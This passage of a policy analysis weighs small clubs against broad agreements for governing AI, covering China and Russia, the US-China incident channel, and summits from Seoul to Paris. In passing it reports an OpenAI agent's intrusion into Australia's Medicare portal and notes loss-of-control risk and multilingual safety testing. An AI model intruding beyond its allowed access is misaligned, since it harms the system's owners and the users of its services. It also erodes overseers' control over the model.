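| Contributions add up, excluded rival speeds up by 26% | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Contributions add up, excluded rival speeds up by 50% | 22.5 | 28.5 |
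| Weakest link, rival does not react | 0 | 30 |
| Weakest link, excluded rival becomes 50% more dangerous | −50 | 30 |

In the weakest-link case, the wider group also achieves nothing if the remaining 5% includes one capable and careless developer. To succeed, a group needs to include every country with such a developer, so five or six countries could be wide enough even if a different group of 150 is not.

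### Which AI risks are like which case

Contributions to safety roughly add up when harm rises with the number of models in use and how much people use them, as with fraud using AI-generated voices or accidents like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. A small club is useful against such harm because careful companies with most of the world's users can prevent most of it, whatever their rivals do.

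A weakest-link risk arises when someone who wants to do harm can choose among models. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the fewest safeguards, so refusals from ten others offer little protection. Open-weight models make this worse because users can remove their safeguards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, more and more developers could be the weakest link, and an agreement that covers all of them today will not cover them all for long.

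Loss of control over a very capable model lies between the two cases. If three developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 49%. If two of them form a club and halve their risk, it falls to 35%, and if all three cut their risk by 30%, it falls to 36%, so the club does about as well as the wider group. But if two developers are already careful, with a 2% chance each, and the third has a 20% chance, the overall chance is 23%. It falls only to about 22% when the two careful developers halve their risk, but to 16% when all three cut theirs by 30%. A club of careful developers is therefore least useful when the outsider is much more careless. China may not be such an outsider, if Clifford's impression of its strict domestic controls was right.

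Safety research follows a different pattern, which Hirshleifer called "best-shot". One laboratory that discovers how to make a model reliable can publish the method for everyone, including companies in countries that belong to no agreement. A few capable countries can do this without waiting for the rest. However, developers must still choose to use the method, and a club may prefer to keep methods secret if they also make models more capable.

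### Proposals for a club of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer accepting the same bargain to competing. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not refute it.

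The most serious objection is that a rival will act to stop the coalition from pulling ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state's bid for dominance in AI would provoke countermeasures, including sabotage of its AI projects. This is the case in the worked example where the excluded rival speeds up, with the added danger of a military clash. Amodei partly answered this objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), arguing that withholding chips from autocracies gives democracies a buffer that lets them build powerful AI more carefully. He also wanted firm limits on how democracies use AI at home, such as a ban on using it for mass surveillance of their citizens.

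The reply is sound only if the lead is long enough and the members use it to slow down. Companies inside the entente compete with each other as well as with China, and each would be tempted to use the extra time to extend its own lead. The members would need to agree on how to use the time, and that agreement could be as hard to reach as one with outsiders.

Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the scientific report agreed at Bletchley, made a more defensive proposal in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He wanted a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies to study how to build safe AI and how to defend people against dangerous AI that others might build. The laboratories would keep some findings secret and work under multilateral oversight, so that no single company or government could use their results for its own ends. Because the plan mainly produces research, it depends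 less than the entente on what China does.

The network's weakness is that companies hold the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, warned that a similar international project on AI safety might not get enough access to models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. But they suggested that a joint project could increase the scale, funding and coordination of the research, and could work alongside the companies' own efforts. Governments could also require companies to grant access, but only the governments that host those companies can easily do so, which in practice makes the network dependent on the United States.

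A later and more detailed plan combines a club of allies with the kind of penalty that Nordhaus recommends. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online in July 2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in a public-private partnership. Belfield argues that this could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than separate efforts by large technology companies or single states. An international agency would also certify countries' rules for frontier AI, and only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. The incentive could be strong because so few companies supply these chips. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear-related goods he compares them with has between six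 and 59 manufacturers.

The penalty lasts only as long as the members control something that outsiders need. An excluded country can smuggle chips, learn to make its own, or find ways to train good models with fewer of them. Belfield accepts part of this objection, writing that his scenarios would be much less compelling if extra computing power stopped improving models, or if developers made large advances in algorithms or in training across many sites. He therefore proposes proceeding in steps, beginning with domestic rules and tests that are useful even if the later institutions are never created.

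In Belfield's plan, the chip agreement is also more open than the partnership, because a country qualifies by how it regulates AI and need not be an ally. The partnership starts with allies, but its last phase, after members have merged their remaining projects into it, is "agreements with adversaries".

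## Should China and Russia have a seat?

The "agreements with adversaries" at the end of Belfield's plan would have to include China, and perhaps Russia. Officials often mention the two countries together, as Sunak did in July 2023, but the arguments for inviting them differ. China builds some of the most capable AI models and already talks to the United States about the dangers of AI. Russia has no comparable models, and its war in Ukraine would make inviting it politically difficult for most hosts.

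### How close China is to the frontier

China's main claim to a seat is that it is the second-largest developer of AI. Horsfall made this case in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, soon after the Bletchley summit, when China was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI and aimed to lead the world by 2030. In 2026, AFP still called the United States and China the two dominant powers (*AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit*, Digital Journal).

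Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is roughly the time between the Bletchley summit and the next one, in Seoul, so if a new capability alarms governments at one summit, a Chinese company may have it by the next. If the gap were much longer, the leading countries could write the rules and let China join later. The estimate is only a rough guide because it measures general ability, and the gap may be wider or narrower for a particular danger such as hacking.

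The gap also matters less when a developer publishes its model. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and at Bletchley Wu Zhaohui defended releasing models openly. If one developer publishes a dangerous model, anyone can download it, so a lag of some months only postpones the risk. The delay is still useful, since defenders can use a stronger model to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers have a similar one. But an agreement on publishing model weights would achieve little without China. American companies publish some of their models too, so Chinese officials could fairly ask what Washington would restrict in return.

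American companies also cite China to explain why they cannot slow down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and seriously threaten national security. A promise by Western companies to slow down is therefore fragile if nobody has asked China for a similar one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

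A large American lead might make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought President Trump was freer to approve discussions with Beijing because he was confident that the United States was ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, the United States may be less willing to negotiate if talks wait until China has caught up.

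### Would China reject rules it did not write?

The GovAI workshop's argument that the British summit might be the only chance to involve China has weakened, although China still belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. China hosted the leaders' meeting of the 21-member Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen in November 2026, and it has a direct dialogue with Washington. China would therefore lose less by missing one summit than it would have in 2023.

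The related claim, that China may reject rules written without it, is harder to test. Chinese officials say they want to help write such rules. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That is consistent with the claim, but a government that asks to be consulted might still adopt a rule it didn't help write if the rule suited it.

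China has also regulated AI at home, and according to Horsfall it did so faster than the United States, the EU or Britain, first with rules on recommendation algorithms and then with rules on synthetic images and chatbots. He saw this as a reason to invite China. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, saw the same rules as a reason not to. It argued in a 2023 essay that they serve political control more than safety, because they require AI-generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and forbid it to subvert state power.

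The essay is right that a country can have strict AI rules without sharing Western aims. A ban on subversive content, for example, doesn't stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. But a government that can already make companies register their models and change what the models produce could also enforce safety tests if it wanted to. Beijing's ability to carry out an agreement is therefore less doubtful than its motives, and a summit is one of the few places where other governments can ask about those motives.

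### Dilution and access to information

Air Street Press took its evidence on dilution mainly from technical standards. China had tried to move decisions about the internet from bodies that include companies and engineers to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where only states can negotiate. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, promoted a new internet protocol that would have let network operators read the content passing through their networks and block it. Air Street Press also accused China of making company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed, and of telling them to obstruct study groups until others accepted Chinese proposals.

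These charges are serious, but they come from an investor's opinion essay and concern a standards body, whose standards can determine which equipment the world buys. A summit declaration usually has no such effect. Even by the essay's account, many of the efforts failed because democracies joined forces against them. Those democracies belonged to the same organisation as China, which suggests that China can have a seat without having control.

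The essay also describes how China used its power as host of the first World Internet Conference. Officials slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and gave them until eight in the morning to suggest changes. A government worried about such methods has good reason to host the meeting itself, with China as a guest, so that it controls the draft.

China could gain information as well as influence. Its officials might learn which dangerous abilities Western testers had found, or which safeguards were easy to defeat. Britain kept China out of the testing talks at Bletchley partly for this reason. The American position has since changed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange "best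 practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

Bessent's proposal does not show that Britain's caution was wrong. Explaining how to test whether a model will help someone build a weapon is much safer than sharing the prompts that made one do so, so a host can discuss the general method with China and keep the detailed results among allies. The exchange could also benefit the West, because foreign governments know little about what Chinese companies test before they release a model that anyone can download.

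### Signing without complying

Liz Truss told Sunak in her letter that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Horsfall accepted that she might be right but still supported the invitation. Air Street Press said China was still violating market-opening commitments it had made to join the World Trade Organization in 2001.

Non-compliance is a small risk for a summit like Bletchley because the declaration contained almost nothing that a country could violate, and other governments gave up nothing in exchange for China's signature. Non-compliance would matter much more under a treaty in which one country slows its companies because another has promised to do the same. The United States and China would each need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. American policy on AI can also change quickly, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's reporting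 rules.

China's record on disasters gives a more specific reason to doubt that it would report AI accidents. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, in work cited by Air Street Press, have described what they call the Chinese Communist Party's "disaster amnesia". Chinese authorities hid the 2002 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS for four months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. Officials might conceal an AI accident in the same way. But OpenAI was also slow to notice and report the Medicare intrusion, so a reporting agreement has to deal with companies that notice accidents late as well as governments that conceal them.

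### What China has signed and what it is building

China's record since 2023 does not fit the picture of a state that signs anything, or of one that blocks everything:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Drafted |
| Ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
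| UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity in developing countries, July 2024 | Drafted | Supported |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Statement of the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Signed | Declined |

China accepted texts about general principles and about sharing AI's benefits. It declined the two from Seoul, which committed governments to work out at what point a model's risks become severe and dealt with armed forces, respectively. Six texts are a small sample, and China may have declined for reasons other than their content, such as South Korea's alliance with the United States. But a country that dislikes a text can dilute it only if the host requires everyone to sign, and in both Seoul cases the other governments went ahead without China's signature.

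The Chinese government has also made proposals and built forums. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the government offered the city as the organization's provisional headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way for developing countries to get access to AI and a say in its rules, so it is closer to a development body than an inspection body. In September 2025 Xi added a Global Governance Initiative, which covers much more than AI, and in October 2026 China held a forum on global governance in Xiongan, near Beijing.

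At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer cooperation on AI and cross-border data flows, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Xi and other Asian leaders want countries to share AI fairly and regulate it. At the same meeting, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology.

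By late 2026 China was asking for global rules, at least in public, and the United States was rejecting them. In the 2023 debate, advocates of a forum of like-minded countries had expected China to hold back democracies that wanted strong common rules. China risks little by asking while the United States is certain to refuse, and nobody has tested how much foreign scrutiny of its companies China would allow. Still, a host can no longer assume that leaving China out would make agreement on common rules easier. The host also has to consider that a developing country not invited to a Western summit may find a Chinese organisation that offers it technology more attractive.

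### The two-country route

The United States and China can also talk without a summit host. Their officials held only one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the talks resumed in September 2026, during trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

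On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text used "artificial intelligence".

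| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What officials want from cooperation | No move towards global governance | Discussion of rules that apply globally |

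The last row matters most. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Wang Yi gave a more cooperative account of the September summit, saying the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

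The incident channel could be useful even if the United States and China never agree on rules. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined American or Chinese AI agents getting into the other country's sensitive infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal. It is unclear how either government would then convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A message sent within hours might prevent retaliation. But the channel would not have helped Australia, because it connects only Washington and Beijing.

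The governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, Stan reports, American negotiators proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define the term. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. A narrow definition could leave out an accident that looked minor at first, while a broad one would require so many reports that each side might fail to make most of them.

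玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives some idea of what Beijing wanted to settle next. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side described three topics:

- The two countries would try to agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.
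- They would place AI governance in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

The reporting rules are the most practical of these, and a country that intended to hide accidents would have little reason to mention consequences for failing to report them. Talks on the wider framework would conflict with Kratsios's limits. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article Caixin published on 24 November 2026, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to the testing practices Bessent had mentioned, so it may be one of the easier subjects to start with.

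It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. UDN reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the exchange as due that month, which suggests that their conversation did not count as the exchange. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th. They may have held it quietly or postponed it.

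Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither remark commits anyone to a specific step.

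Bessent was more definite the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The agreement gives neither military a rule to follow, because only one side has described it and this question remains open.

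Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would also cover other military operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, he said, so a rule that slowed them down would put them at a military disadvantage.

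The talks are also vulnerable because they depend on trade diplomacy. Officials prepared the November exchange as part of the economic and trade consultations, UDN reports. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Experts told the Associated Press that the measure closed a loophole through which China had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best AI chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the two countries' trade truce runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The presidents still discussed AI, which shows that the two governments can cooperate on some risks while competing over chips. But if the truce collapses, the AI talks may stop too.

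Chan thought that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bilateral talks can still carry urgent warnings between the two main AI powers, but they do not replace a summit, because they give other countries no say and depend on the relations between two presidents. A summit that includes China lets the other governments question China themselves, and gives the two powers a reason to keep talking when their relations are bad.

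### What Russia would bring

The arguments based on technical strength do not apply to Russia. Sber, Yandex and other Russian companies build Russian-language models, but none is a leading developer of frontier AI. Western sanctions and export controls restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, and its economy is only about a tenth the size of China's. If every frontier developer adopted the same safety tests, the tests would be almost as effective without Russia's participation.

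Russia has another kind of power as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, where it can veto binding decisions. The veto could not stop states from signing an AI treaty or the General Assembly from setting up a panel of experts. It would matter if an AI agency relied on the Council to punish violations, or if the Council created the agency's inspectorate. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the panel shut down within weeks. Founders of an AI agency can protect it from the veto by keeping its mandate independent of the Council, but they cannot give it the Council's power to impose sanctions that bind every state.

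Russia's hackers are a more direct concern. Western governments have blamed its intelligence services for some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, including the NotPetya malware of 2017. Skilled attackers do not need to build a frontier model, because they can download an open-weight one or try to steal a better one. As a user of AI, Russia is therefore part of the risk that a summit discusses. But inviting it might not reduce that risk. With Russian officials in the room, other governments would probably say even less about the attacks they fear from states than they did in front of China at Bletchley.

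The nuclear argument for including Russia is better. Russia and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, and New START, the treaty that limited their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. If either country let AI shorten the time for deciding on a launch, or if a faulty AI system reported an attack that was not happening, every country would be in danger. The understanding between Biden and Xi about keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons did not include Russia.

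That argument applies to talks about nuclear weapons, where Russia has something the others need. The Soviet Union helped found the IAEA during the Cold War, so hostility alone need not keep a country out. But the Soviet Union had a nuclear programme for the new agency to deal with, whereas Russia has very little of what would be needed at a summit on testing frontier models.

### Russia's position on AI rules

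Russia has mostly resisted new discussions of AI and security at the UN. When the Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, the Russian representative questioned whether the Council should discuss it and preferred to leave it to specialised bodies. On autonomous weapons, Russia argues that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient, opposes a new treaty and wants to keep the talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus and a single state can block them.

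Russia's votes at the UN fit this position. In December 2023 it was one of four states, along with India, to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. A year later Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a resolution on AI in the military domain. But Russia let both 2024 resolutions on civilian AI, one American and one Chinese, pass without a vote. It seems to object more to military restrictions than to AI cooperation in general.

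President Vladimir Putin has also presented AI as a question of national independence. In 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, he called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous. Many developing countries share his worry about depending on a few foreign companies. In Russia's case, however, this worry suggests that the government wants its own AI more than it wants limits on anyone's AI, and there is little sign that a seat at a safety summit would change this.

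### The cost of inviting Russia

A host that invited Russia during the war might lose other guests. Ukraine, which attended the Bletchley summit, and its European supporters would probably object to sitting down with Russian ministers. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, European leaders gathered in Berlin in support of Ukraine, indignant that Trump had called Putin a friend and that Europe had no part in the talks. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that the Shenzhen meeting had helped Putin escape "pariah status".

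Inviting Russia also poses a legal problem, because the International Criminal Court has issued warrants for Putin and five other people over alleged crimes in Ukraine, which Russia denies. Members of the court must arrest anyone it seeks who enters their territory. Britain, France, South Korea and Barbados are members, while the United States, China and India are not. Mongolia, another member, received Putin in 2024 without arresting him, but few democratic governments would want to follow that example. A host could avoid the problem by inviting a Russian scientist or a junior official, who would have less authority to commit the government.

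Holding the talks at the UN avoids much of the political difficulty of inviting Russia. Russia attends a UN dialogue because it is a member state, so no government has to choose to invite it. But Russia can then slow down any text that needs everyone's consent.

### Shenzhen and the missing subject

The Shenzhen meeting was the first between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers and lasted about 90 minutes. It brought together the two leading AI powers and the country whose absence matters most on nuclear questions, so it was an obvious opportunity to discuss AI among the three. The published declaration does not mention the subject. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, lists four areas of agreement:

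- The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.
- They called for reform of the UN.
- They planned to increase supplies of refined fuel.
- They defended the immunity of state officials and told international courts not to exceed their authority.

Trump met Xi and Putin separately in Shenzhen. The discussion of guardrails and human control that Trump and Bessent reported took place in the meeting with Xi. Sputnik cites the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that Ukraine was the main subject of the meeting with Putin. The three leaders may have mentioned AI in private, but they announced nothing about it.

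The declaration is also weak on the subjects it covers. The leaders gave no timetable for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin acknowledged that they had set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) argues that the leaders mainly protected themselves from accountability. Smaller countries feared that the three might divide the world into spheres of influence, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026). Governments with that fear are unlikely to welcome even sensible AI rules from the same three leaders.

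If the promised dialogue on nuclear risks begins, the United States and China could use it to ask Russia to join their 2024 understanding that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The request would be short and would not require Russia to reveal anything about its models. Joining would involve Russia in the one part of AI safety where its consent is essential, without making a summit host choose between Russia and Ukraine.

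## What have forums with different memberships achieved since 2023?

Since the Bletchley summit, governments have discussed AI in forums with many different memberships, from a video call between ten allied leaders to a dialogue open to every UN member. The table lists the main ones, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which AI safety institutes work together.

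| Forum and date | Who attended | Who signed or joined | Who stayed out | What they promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' session, 21 May 2024 | Leaders of allied states, company heads | 10 states and the EU | China, most other Bletchley guests | Cooperation on safety science | The network of institutes |
| Seoul ministers' session, 22 May 2024 | Ministers and officials, including China's | 27 states and the EU | China | Work on shared risk thresholds and compatible tests | No shared thresholds |
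| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | AI companies | 16 companies, 4 more later | Alibaba, DeepSeek | A published safety framework from each company | About a dozen frameworks by February 2025 |
| Network of institutes, from November 2024 | Government testers | 9 states and the EU at launch | China | Joint tests and shared methods | Three joint exercises by July 2025 |
| Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 | Participants from over 100 countries | About 60 states and organisations, including China | United States, Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | A fund for public-interest AI, an energy observatory |
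| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Governments, companies, researchers | About 90 states and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Wider access to AI, voluntary cooperation | Another summit planned in Switzerland for 2027 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all UN members | 40 experts on the panel | The United States voted against the panel's members | Yearly scientific reports and a yearly debate | A brief on AI capacity in November 2026 |
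| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | About 50 leaders, executives and experts | 6 states and 10 companies at first | United States, China, Google, Meta | Independent tests, incident warnings, ways to shut models down | 18 leaders and 11 companies by 23 November, by Macron's count |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November 2026 | More than 250 participants | Nobody (the hosts issued the text) | No sign of American or Chinese backing | Talks on a risk-management framework | Deadline in November 2027 |

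### Seoul: three groups in two days

South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit six months after Bletchley. Leaders, ministers and companies made separate promises there, which can be compared with little difference in date, hosts or subject.

The leaders met first at the AI Seoul Summit and issued a public declaration. The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. The ten states are the G7 members plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Matt Clifford listed the same ten as parties to the testing agreement at Bletchley, where these allies had met behind closed doors in 2023.

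Its wording was as general as the Bletchley Declaration's. An annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), was more useful. In it, the same leaders endorsed joint work by the public institutes that some of them had created. According to a UK government press release, the institutes would share information about what models can do and where they fail, and would monitor particular incidents.

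Ministers from a larger group met the next day. Mexico and New Zealand signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Neither had signed the Bletchley Declaration, though New Zealand had been on the guest list for Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed the declaration but did not sign the Seoul statement, though China had sent a delegation and the EU's signature still covered Ireland.

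The ministers promised more than the leaders. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that they promised to jointly identify the level at which a model's risks become unacceptable without safeguards, and to make their safety tests compatible. They wanted proposals on these thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris, but governments have still not agreed on any thresholds.

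The third set of promises came from sixteen AI developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the risks it considered intolerable, publish a framework for managing them before the Paris summit, and hold back a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits. About a dozen companies, apparently not including Zhipu, had published a framework by around the time of that summit. This result was better than the ministers', but each company wrote its own rules and could change them.

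The ministers did keep another promise, which was to support further editions of the scientific report that the 28 countries had commissioned at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Yoshua Bengio's panel produced an interim version for the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report began in a forum that included China, so large groups can produce more than declarations, at least when scientists do the work and don't need ministers to agree on every sentence.

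### What the institutes tested together

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All of them except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

They had run their first joint exercise before that meeting. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, command of several languages and a tendency to invent facts when summarising a document. They mainly wanted to find out whether different teams would get the same results from the same model. Small differences in method, such as how a question is phrased, can change a score, and governments that want to rely on each other's tests need to know how large these effects are.

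In the second exercise, Singapore coordinated tests of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The testers tried to get the models to help with crimes or reveal private information. The safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and skill at hacking.

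No large summit has produced anything as practical as the network's testing exercises. It is less clear that the network succeeded because it was small and like-minded. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which a Chinese or Brazilian laboratory could have downloaded and tested in the same way. More members would also have brought more languages.

Trust mattered more for tests of unreleased models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. Both companies had agreements with the two governments. This cooperation went deeper than the network's exercises, but it involved only two countries, and other members of the network had no right to the same access.

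The network changed its name in December 2025, following changes in American and British policy. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States had removed "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. The network is still a point of reference for governments, since the signatories of the Paris Call promised to build on its work, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

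### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, weaker texts

France called the next meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a wider agenda. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. According to the Royal United Services Institute's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the organisers removed almost all discussion of risk from the main programme. The companies' main promise from Seoul fell due at this summit, but researchers presented the companies' safety frameworks, along with new security threats, at events that participating organisations had arranged at short notice in hotels around Paris. Bengio's report was discussed in a back room.

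The AI Action Summit's closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects the new agenda. Its priorities include access for poorer countries, open models, jobs and the environment. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, but added no new ones on dangerous models. They also looked forward to China's World AI Conference.

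The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the Paris AI declaration. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives 62 signatories, probably because the EU and the African Union Commission also signed and others joined late. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, welcomed the declaration's reference to reliable information but complained that the text contained no concrete measures.

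China signed the Paris AI summit agreement, which France had written, while France's allies the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, Britain found the text unclear on global governance and objected that it did not deal with national security. The American government disliked the move towards regulation, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much of it could hold the industry back.

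RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have refused in order to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a disagreement with President Trump, who had returned to office three weeks earlier. Either way, inviting only these three allies would not have produced a common text.

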